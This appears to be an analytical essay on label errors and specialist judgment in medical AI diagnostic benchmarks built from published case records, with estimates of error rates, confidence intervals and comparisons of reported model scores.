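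*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) gives a real example of a doubtful "mistake", though from hospital admissions rather than case records. An AI agent called Decision2Care kept a wrong diagnosis with a stated confidence of at least 70% in only four of 546 admissions. In one of them, a scan report from the day after surgeons removed the patient's gallbladder described blood in the abdomen. The agent diagnosed the bleeding, but the reference was cholecystitis, the gallbladder inflammation that had led to the operation. The patient had both, and the agent's answer counted as wrong because the hospital had recorded the earlier problem as the principal diagnosis.

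### How many reference diagnoses are probably wrong

Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of the gatekeeper's responses, and the physicians flagged eight as potentially problematic. Buckley and colleagues had ten physicians annotate 20 case reports each. None of the checks on these benchmarks tested whether the patients had the diseases given as final diagnoses. No known audit of the Case Records has tested this either, so any figure for e is an estimate from indirect evidence.

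Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, used a dataset whose builders started with 310 recent Case Records and excluded ten that either had no definitive diagnosis or were too long for the models. At most 3.2% of the records therefore lacked a definitive diagnosis. Excluding those without one removes the diagnoses that the doctors knew to be uncertain, but leaves any that they confidently got wrong.

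The rates from earlier sections give a rough estimate of those. The shares of records in this table are guesses.

| How doctors settled the diagnosis | Assumed share of records | Assumed share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, surgery or autopsy | 60% | 1 to 5% |
| A decisive laboratory or genetic test | 25% | 0.5 to 1% |
| Criteria, images, exclusion or the doctors' conclusion | 15% | 3 to 10% |
| All records | 100% | 1.2 to 4.8% |

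The last group's range starts near the 4% misdiagnosis rate that follow-up found among patients with apparent conversion symptoms, and it ends well below the 18% rate among patients referred with a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis. The total doesn't depend much on the guessed shares. If the last group made up 30% of the records and tissue diagnoses only 45%, the upper end of the total would rise from 4.8% to 5.5%.

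A reasonable range for e is therefore 1 to 5%, or 4 to 19 of the 377 records that CPC-Bench uses to score diagnoses. The examples above use the pessimistic end, 5%. This range covers only records that are seriously wrong about the main disease. Outdated names and omitted second diseases would add to it.

### Label error and sampling error in current scores

The newest published score is for MAI-DxO, the Microsoft system that Nori and colleagues described in 2025, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026), published on 27 October, reports that it diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for physicians who could use reference materials. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, also describes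 it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. The physicians in the 2025 preprint, who could not look anything up, scored 20%.

*Jev in Medicine* (September 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 34 NEJM Case Challenges, in which the journal's readers vote on a list of possible answers. The model chose the right answer in 82.4% of the cases. In the 33 cases with a closed poll, an average of 31.2% of readers had voted for the right answer.

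Sampling error arises because another set of cases would have given a somewhat different score. For a score m on n cases, the 95% margin is approximately

1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

At 85% accuracy, this is 3.6 percentage points for 377 cases, 4.0 for 304, and about 9 for the 56 cases that Nori and colleagues held out as a test set. The intervals below use this formula, except for GPT-6 Sol, where *Jev in Medicine* reports an interval suited to small samples.

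| Source and date | System | Cases | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckley and colleagues, 2025 | o3, list of ten | 377 | 84% | 80 to 88% |
| Lopez and colleagues, March 2026 | GPT-5, list of diagnoses | 61 | 82.5% | 73 to 92% |
| *Jev in Medicine*, September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, multiple choice | 34 | 82.4% | 67 to 92% |
| IBTimes UK, October 2026 | MAI-DxO, one answer | 304 | 83.2% | 79 to 87% |

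The four scores are very close, but mostly by coincidence. Picking a diagnosis from a short list is easier than naming one unaided, and a system that lists ten diagnoses has ten chances to include the right one. We therefore can't tell from the table whether the newer models are better than o3.

On 34 or 61 cases, sampling error is clearly the bigger problem. On 377 cases, the sampling margin is 3.6 points and label errors could shift the score by 1 to 5 points, so either could be larger. Four times as many records would halve the sampling margin but would not change the effect of label errors. Buckley and colleagues count 937 diagnostic records since 2000, enough to reduce the margin to 2.3 points. But the older records would include diagnoses made under older rules, so e would probably rise as the margin fell. A confidence interval would not reflect that rise, because its formula treats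 every reference diagnosis as correct.

The gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians is too large for label errors to explain. If 5% of the labels are wrong, they can shift each score by at most 5 points, and so account for at most 10 points of the 47-point difference. Gaps between leading models are much smaller. On *KlinikeBench* (2026), a set of 333 clinical tasks that also scores the questions a model asks and the tools it uses, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each got 90.7% of the diagnoses right and GPT-6 Astra got 87.4%. On a benchmark with 5% of its labels wrong, two equally good systems could differ by that much if the share of wrong diagnoses they repeated differed by about 66 percentage points (70% against 4%, for instance).

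### Re-reading the records

The most direct way to estimate e is to have specialists re-read a random sample of the records blind, with the scans and test results as well as the slides. If they re-read 300 records and found nine wrong diagnoses, the estimate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 5.6%.

A review of that size is practical. For *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), panels of specialists reviewed 300 inpatient records from a South African public hospital and agreed on a diagnosis for each. The records included notes, scans and laboratory results. The study then compared the diagnoses of the ward doctors and ten AI models with those of the panels.

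The method assumes that the re-readers are more reliable than the original doctors. Suppose the published diagnoses are wrong in 2% of records and the re-readers make unrelated mistakes in another 3%. They will disagree with about 5% of the records, so counting every disagreement as a label error would more than double the true rate. If the re-readers instead share the original doctors' mistakes, they will undercount the errors. Even a perfect review would give only an imprecise estimate of c, the share of wrong diagnoses that a system repeats. If a system had repeated five of the nine wrong diagnoses, the 95% interval for c would run from about 21% to 86%.

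Re-reading only the records on which a strong system disagrees with the reference would take less work than re-reading every record and would find label errors quickly, but it would miss every error the system repeats. If 15 of 377 reference diagnoses are wrong and the system repeats nine of them, the review will find at most six. Correcting those six could raise the system's score but not lower it, and the system would still get credit for the nine wrong diagnoses it repeated.

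### Estimating accuracy without a trusted answer

A latent class model takes diagnoses of the same patients from several fallible sources and estimates each source's accuracy from how often the sources agree. It treats none of the diagnoses as the truth. In the simplest version, each source gives a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether a lesion is cancer, and is as accurate on patients with the disease as on those without it. The sources' mistakes must also be independent.

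Let the sources be the published diagnosis (1) and two AI systems (2 and 3), with accuracies p₁, p₂ and p₃. Sources 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is A₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). If d = 2p − 1 for each source, this rearranges to 2A₁₂ − 1 = d₁d₂. The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they yield

d₁ = √[(2A₁₂ − 1)(2A₁₃ − 1) / (2A₂₃ − 1)].

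Suppose the published diagnosis agrees with one AI system in 86% of cases and with the other in 81.5%, and the AI systems agree with each other in 78%. Then d₁ = √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.90, which makes the published diagnosis 95% accurate. The same method gives accuracies of 90% and 85% for the AI systems, and it doesn't require knowing any patient's true diagnosis.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the three sources make errors independently, which shared training makes doubtful. Suppose the published diagnosis is still 95% accurate and the AI systems 90% and 85%, but the AI systems make many of the same mistakes and agree with each other in 90% of cases. The formula then estimates accuracies of 88% for the published diagnosis and 98% and 92% for the AI systems, which ranks the most accurate source last.

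The data may give no sign that this has happened. The usual version of the model lets each source have different error rates for sick and healthy patients, which makes seven unknowns. Three yes-or-no answers supply exactly seven independent frequencies, so none are left to test the assumption. Researchers can add more sources, or specify which ones share mistakes, but they have to justify that choice from outside the data. Case records also end in hundreds of different diseases, most of which appear only a few times, too few to estimate how often doctors mistake one particular disease for another.

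### Reporting accuracy by strength of confirmation

Separate scores for strongly and weakly confirmed diagnoses would also help here, because a single average can hide the difference between them. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays, using the majority label from five other radiologists as the reference. The three averaged 95% accuracy where all five had agreed and 63% where the five had split three to two.

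Split labels also hid differences between radiologists and AI models. In spotting support devices, radiologists had an F1 score of 98% on X-rays with unanimous labels, more than 22 points above both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On X-rays with split labels, the radiologists scored 72% and the models averaged 76%, so testing on those X-rays alone would have made the models look as good as the radiologists.

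The method assumes that an expert's chance of matching the majority equals the share of experts who formed it. It therefore measures agreement, and five radiologists can agree on a wrong diagnosis. It also needs several opinions on each case, but a case record usually gives only one final diagnosis. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a single opinion is not evidence of full agreement, because nobody knows what a second expert would have said.

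Sorting the records by type of evidence instead works only if the type is a good guide to reliability. "Biopsy" would cover both an unmistakable cancer and the ambiguous arteries in Case 36-2008, so a specialist might have to grade the evidence within each type. The groups may also differ in difficulty, so a low score on the weakly confirmed records could mean that those patients were harder to diagnose. Comparing two systems within the same group avoids this problem, but the groups are small. If 15% of CPC-Bench's 377 records were weakly confirmed, that group would have 57 records, and a system's score of 85% on it would have a sampling margin of about 9 points.

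## Whether case records escape specialist judgment or relocate it

How firmly doctors confirmed a diagnosis also affects how far an evaluator can do without specialists. The argument that case records make specialists unnecessary for grading has four premises:

1. Doctors fixed the diagnosis independently of the answer that the evaluator is scoring.
2. The diagnosis rests on evidence that the system did not see.
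3. Nobody needs specialist training to interpret that evidence.
4. Nobody needs specialist training to decide whether the system's answer matches the diagnosis.

If all four were true of every record, grading would only require comparing two names, but whether they are true depends on the record. A record is strong when a laboratory identified a microbe or a poison, as in the mpox and lead poisoning cases. It is weak when doctors applied criteria to a scan, as they do for multiple sclerosis, or interpreted an ambiguous slide, as in Case 36-2008.

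### Testing the premises

The system's answers may not be independent of the published diagnoses. Doctors settled both kinds of diagnosis before anyone ran the system, but it may have learned the diagnosis from the journal. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) checked for this in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, when they tested OpenAI's o1-preview on 143 Case Records. Its lists of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 79.8% of the records published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of the later ones. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.59), but the percentages imply only about 34 later records, which is too few to rule out even a 20-point advantage from memorisation.

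Doctors' own use of AI is a newer threat to the independence of recorded diagnoses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, and 15.6% used ChatGPT for clinical questions. The result of a PCR test for mpox is the same whether a doctor or a chatbot suggested the test. But if a chatbot persuades a doctor that an unclear scan shows MS, anyone who later tests that chatbot on the case is grading it partly against its own opinion.

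The two kinds differ more sharply in whether the diagnosis rests on evidence left out of the presentation. The mpox presentation stops before the PCR result, while an MS presentation may include the scan on which the doctors based their diagnosis.

Anyone can see that a lead level more than twenty times normal is high, but some laboratory results take training to interpret. In Case 18-2022, which Brodeur and colleagues reprint in part, the patient had too little phosphate in the blood, and doctors measured FGF23, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete phosphate. The result was 202 units against an upper limit of 180. The doctors took this modest excess as confirmation that the hormone was causing the shortage. They had good reason to, since the kidneys were also excreting more than twice as much phosphate as they should have been. Someone without training would not know whether so small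 an excess confirmed the cause.

Even a test result that is easy to read depends on trained people to produce it. The deciding test in Case 30-2023 was the patient's blood ammonia level, which was 90 against an upper limit of 48. Nina Gold, a doctor at the conference, warned that the result can be falsely high if the sample is drawn with a tourniquet, kept off ice or sent late. The patient's level stayed high on repeat tests, which makes a spoiled sample unlikely.

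Judging whether a model's answer matches the published diagnosis can also take medical knowledge, however well supported the diagnosis is. Case 36-2021 ended in infection with the bacterium *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*. o1-preview listed anthrax first and "erysipeloid infection" third, with the bacterium's name in brackets, so a layman could have matched it by spelling. The older GPT-4 had listed erysipelas caused by a streptococcus. Physicians gave its list 3 out of 5, a fail, but a marker who didn't know that erysipelas and erysipeloid are different infections might well have passed it. Physicians also disagree about some matches. The two who marked o1-preview's lists gave the same score in 120 of the 143 cases (84%, kappa 0.66) and settled the other 23 by discussion.

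All four premises are nearly true for a record like the mpox one. For the opening section's example of MS diagnosed from a scan, we can be sure of little except that the doctors decided first. By the previous section's rough guesses, about a quarter of the records end in a decisive laboratory or genetic test. Most of the others rest on tissue, and whether they are closer to the mpox case or the MS case depends on how clear the slide is.

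### The case for relocation

A critic can accept the strong records and still argue that they depend on specialist judgment. On this view, specialists made the necessary judgments earlier, when they selected the case, read the evidence, named the disease and wrote the scoring rules.

Researchers select among case records again after the journal's editors have chosen which to publish. In one of their tests, Brodeur and colleagues had o1-preview propose the next investigation, and they left out seven records because no test plan applied to them. Bokov and colleagues used 110 of their 300 records for physicians' annotations and for calibrating the judge model, which left 190 for the evaluation itself. They also used the published diagnosis only to check diagnostic agreement, not as a full answer key for managing the patient.

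Scoring rules contain medical opinions too. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a scale for test plans on these conferences. A plan gets 2 points if it matches the reference or "appropriately extends it", and 1 point if it is different but clinically reasonable. Only a clinician can say what is appropriate or reasonable. In Case 3-2022, a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than thirty tests, including a possible bone marrow biopsy, and scored 1. allenlimd gives this example in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which reprints a letter about the study, and objects that the scale never penalises unnecessary tests. Whether to deduct a point for a needless biopsy is a value judgment, and whoever wrote the scale made it before any system was tested.

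Buckley and colleagues complain that most evaluations score only the final diagnosis and ignore the discussant's reasoning, which they, like Castleman, consider more important. But scoring an explanation takes more than checking whether two diagnoses match, so the more of a doctor's work an evaluator wants to score, the more specialist judgment the marking requires.

The broad claim that case records relocate specialist judgment is hard to deny, because specialists were involved in every diagnosis, including the lead poisoning. For the same reason, it proves less than its supporters may want. It is more useful to ask whether another competent specialist would have reached the same answer. A second laboratory would have found the lead, but a second pathologist might have read the arteries in Case 36-2008 differently. Of these two cases, only the score for Case 36-2008 depends on which specialist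 made the judgment.

### Is every ground truth constructed?

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, defend the more radical view that every ground truth is a human construction and none is objective. People decide what problem to solve, which sources to trust and what to record. They could have decided otherwise, so any dataset is one of many possible ground truths for the same task. Its reliability is "situated", meaning it holds only in a particular context.

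They apply this even to direct measurement. In one of their examples, researchers trained a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When they grouped the same pixels into 5 broader types, a new model reached 92%. Which set of types is right depends on what the map is for. An evaluator of diagnoses similarly has to choose how specific a diagnosis should be, because a system will match "inflammation of the arteries" more often than "giant-cell arteritis".

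Expert labels also involve choices about how to record uncertainty. A widely used dataset that classes mushrooms as edible or poisonous counts those of unknown edibility as poisonous and does not mark which ones they are. A benchmark loses information in the same way when it records a "probable" diagnosis without the qualifier. Högberg and colleagues also reject treating experts as always right or as neutral recorders, since medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings.

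Gitau reaches a similar position by drawing on Ludwik Fleck, who argued in 1935 that scientific facts arise within "thought collectives", communities that share instruments, concepts and unwritten standards. On this view, a diagnosis is a judgment within a professional tradition, shaped by the observer's training, the hospital's protocols and the treatments available. When two haematologists disagree about whether a cell is a plasma cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A correct diagnosis is then one that fits the standard, so a system that scores 94% has agreed with a consensus 94% of the time.

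A realist can accept much of this and still insist that some evidence can reasonably be read only one way. People chose to measure lead, picked the unit and drew the line between normal and high, but no reasonable change to those choices would have made the lead level normal in the woman initially treated for porphyria. A microbe cultured from a patient's blood limits interpretation in much the same way. The sample can be contaminated, but a laboratory can take another, and the second result doesn't depend on what anyone wants to find.

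The lead-poisoning case is difficult to reconcile with the idea that a diagnosis is correct when it coheres with a professional standard. The woman's doctors shared a tradition, and for four days porphyria fitted what they knew. Gitau could answer that the standard also required them to consider lead, so the first diagnosis failed by the profession's own rules. But if nobody had measured the lead and every colleague had accepted porphyria, she would still have had lead poisoning, and treating her for porphyria would have left the lead in her body. Anyone who worries about label errors needs to allow that a diagnosis can be wrong about the patient, whatever the profession thinks.

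Högberg and colleagues also seem to need a truth that doesn't depend on the label. In another of their Mars examples, researchers counted a crater as fresh only if they had images from before and after the impact. The paper concludes that the researchers probably labelled some "genuinely fresh impacts" as not fresh. A crater labelled not fresh can still be fresh only if its age doesn't depend on the label.

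The constructionist argument is strongest for diagnoses whose boundaries were set by people. Doctors chose the 10% plasma cell threshold for myeloma, and if two careful counts fall on either side of it, there may be no further fact about which diagnosis is correct. Doctors also agreed on what "lead poisoning" means, but whether a patient's blood contains lead doesn't depend on that agreement. So it is fair to call a benchmark a construction, but misleading to suggest that all its diagnoses are equally open to dispute.

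### What an earlier judgment gains

In a good case record, someone makes the final diagnosis after the deciding test, using a tissue sample or laboratory result that the discussant and the AI system don't have. That person need not be a better diagnostician than the system, because they have more evidence. Relocating the judgment would achieve little if the same doctor made it from the same evidence.

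This partly answers Högberg and colleagues' question of how human-made labels can be used to evaluate a system meant to surpass humans. An ordinary pathologist with a clear slide can correct a brilliant physician or a highly capable system that lacks the slide, but loses this advantage when the system gets the slide too.

A case record also brings in different people, including a pathologist who has never seen the system's answer and so can't be swayed by its fluent prose. But the Case Records' contributors mostly work at one hospital and may share its habits. Högberg and colleagues note that builders of medical AI sometimes prefer labels from elite hospitals, but a hospital's prestige isn't evidence that a particular slide was read correctly.

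A specialist makes the judgment once, so every system is compared with the same answer and none is put at a disadvantage by a stricter doctor. The record also gives the reasons for the diagnosis, so any pathologist can read why James Stone ruled out Wegener's granulomatosis in Case 36-2008 and dispute his reasoning. Doctors who grade a chatbot's answers often give no reasons.

The drawback is that a bad decision lasts. Högberg and colleagues describe how researchers in the 1990s shrank a set of handwritten digit images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because their computers were slow. Thousands of later programs can read digits only at that size. A wrong final diagnosis could similarly spread through benchmarks, since evaluators copy it without checking with the hospital.

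### When the system may be right

Suppose a system reads Case 36-2008 and answers Wegener's granulomatosis, and the judge model marks the answer wrong. The answer may reflect something the doctors underrated, or it may be mistaken.

When a diagnostic system disagrees with the record, the record is still more likely to be right. In an invented example, 30 of 1,000 reference diagnoses are wrong. The system is right on 90% of the other 970, so it wrongly disagrees with the record 97 times. Of the 30 wrong diagnoses, it repeats 12, corrects 9 and replaces 9 with other mistakes. It therefore disagrees with the record 115 times and is right in 9 of those, or 8%. If its accuracy on the correctly labelled records rises to 98%, that share rises to about 24%. An evaluator who always sides with the record will usually be right, but won't find out in which disagreements the record was wrong.

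It isn't obvious who could judge whether an AI system is right when it disagrees with a published diagnosis. Another AI system may share the first one's mistakes. A physician who reads the published record has the same text as the system and may be the weaker diagnostician, so their verdict means little unless they can point to a specific error. A pathologist with the original slides has evidence the system lacked, but if the slides are ambiguous, their reading is only a second opinion.

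New evidence would be more useful than any of these opinions. The hospital may have kept tissue to stain again, or the patient may have developed kidney or lung disease in later years, which would make Wegener's granulomatosis much more likely. Specialists would have to request and interpret this evidence, so the dispute would still depend on their judgment. But they would be judging something that neither the original doctors nor the system had seen.

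A system can sometimes make the decision easier by proposing a test. If one had read the porphyria findings and suggested measuring lead, a blood sample would have settled the diagnosis without a specialist having to compare the system's reasoning with the doctors'. This works while a patient is being treated, but rarely for a published case, because the useful blood sample is long gone. If no new evidence is available, the honest course is to mark the answer as disputed or leave the record out.

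### What the emergency department reviewers scored against

Evaluators can also avoid published records and have doctors mark answers about ordinary patients. Brodeur and colleagues did this in another part of their study, whose final version *Science* published on 30 April 2026. Doctors scored the answers of an AI system and of other doctors against a final diagnosis that the scorers had set themselves.

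According to the preprint, the researchers randomly chose 80 patients admitted through the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but could retrieve data for only 79. Two attending physicians independently read each patient's entire medical record, including follow-up visits, and wrote a final diagnosis. They resolved disagreements in person.

OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and two other attending physicians then listed up to five diagnoses at triage, at the emergency doctor's evaluation, and at admission. A language model rewrote the lists in a uniform style. The reviewers who had set the final diagnoses scored the lists without being told who wrote them, and when asked to guess, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. A list passed if it contained the final diagnosis or something very close.

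The published version covers 76 patients:

| Moment | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The first physician's success rate rose by almost 24 percentage points between triage and admission, which shows how much later evidence helps. It also explains how the two reviewers could grade a system that outperformed doctors like themselves. They knew what had happened next, so they didn't need to be better diagnosticians than the system or the doctors it was compared with. The experiment resembles a case record in this respect, since both move the specialists' judgment to the end of the patient's stay.

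The preprint's patients are also more typical than the journal's, because nobody picked them for being instructive. But no editor required a confirmed diagnosis. Some of the final diagnoses may rest on a biopsy or a culture and others on what the treating doctors wrote, and the preprint doesn't separate them. Its results also omit how often the two reviewers initially disagreed about the final diagnosis, which would be the best available clue to how contestable those diagnoses were.

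The scores at admission need particular care because, by then, the notes given to the contestants included the admitting doctor's own assessment and plan. The reviewers had read those notes too. If the admitting doctor was wrong and nobody found out, a contestant could pass by agreeing with the doctor.

At admission, o1 beat the first physician by 62 patients to 60, so changing the final diagnosis of two patients could have erased its lead. At triage, the gap was nine patients. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield called the triage gap genuine but noted that the study had not analysed where, or for whom, the model fails. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion from notes, not to make decisions in real time.

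The letter that allenlimd reprints describes the triage figures as how often the correct diagnosis came first, but the preprint's method gives credit for a correct diagnosis anywhere in the list. The letter's broader criticism, that such scoring favours whoever lists the most diagnoses, applies less to the triage figures than elsewhere in the study, because nobody could list more than five.

### When doctors mark without a recorded diagnosis

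Many medical questions have no final diagnosis to check against. In *ClinEdge* (2026), experts grade a response to a real patient's case as a whole, including how it reads the images and what treatment it proposes. Accuracy counts for 40% of the weighted score, clinical reasoning for 30%, and thoroughness and clinical relevance for 15% each. An answer rated 3 out of 5 for accuracy and 5 for everything else would score 4.2, while one rated 5 for accuracy and 2 for everything else would score 3.2. Whether the first answer is better depends on what the evaluators value, and every score reflects that preference through the weights.

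In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians decide whether a chatbot's reply meets a written criterion, for example about referring someone to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 such decisions by 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians passed 77% of the replies, and two of them deciding at random at that rate would disagree only 35.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore about 1 − 0.225/0.354, or 0.36. The physicians who compared o1-preview's lists with the final diagnoses of case records reached a kappa of 0.66. The two figures come from different scales and tasks, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is what one would expect if a recorded diagnosis makes marking easier.

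Differences in how harshly physicians marked explain almost none of the disagreement. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular reply and occasion for the remaining 81.8%. No physician marked the same reply twice, so carelessness can't be separated from considered differences of opinion. A majority vote would seldom settle a disagreement, because 94.1% of the combinations had exactly two markers. Treating one physician's mark as the truth would make it impossible to tell a chatbot that was wrong from one that agreed with the other physician.

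For some of the conversations, other physicians had recorded what made the question uncertain. Markers disagreed 28.0% of the time when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when medicine itself had no clear answer. Part of that increase may come from the criteria, since physicians also disagreed most about whether a reply should have asked for more context. This kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing information would leave most disagreements unresolved.

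Case records probably have few gaps in information, because their writers choose the details with the diagnosis in mind. If missing information makes doctors disagree, some of the agreement that evaluators get from case records comes from how the writers chose those details.
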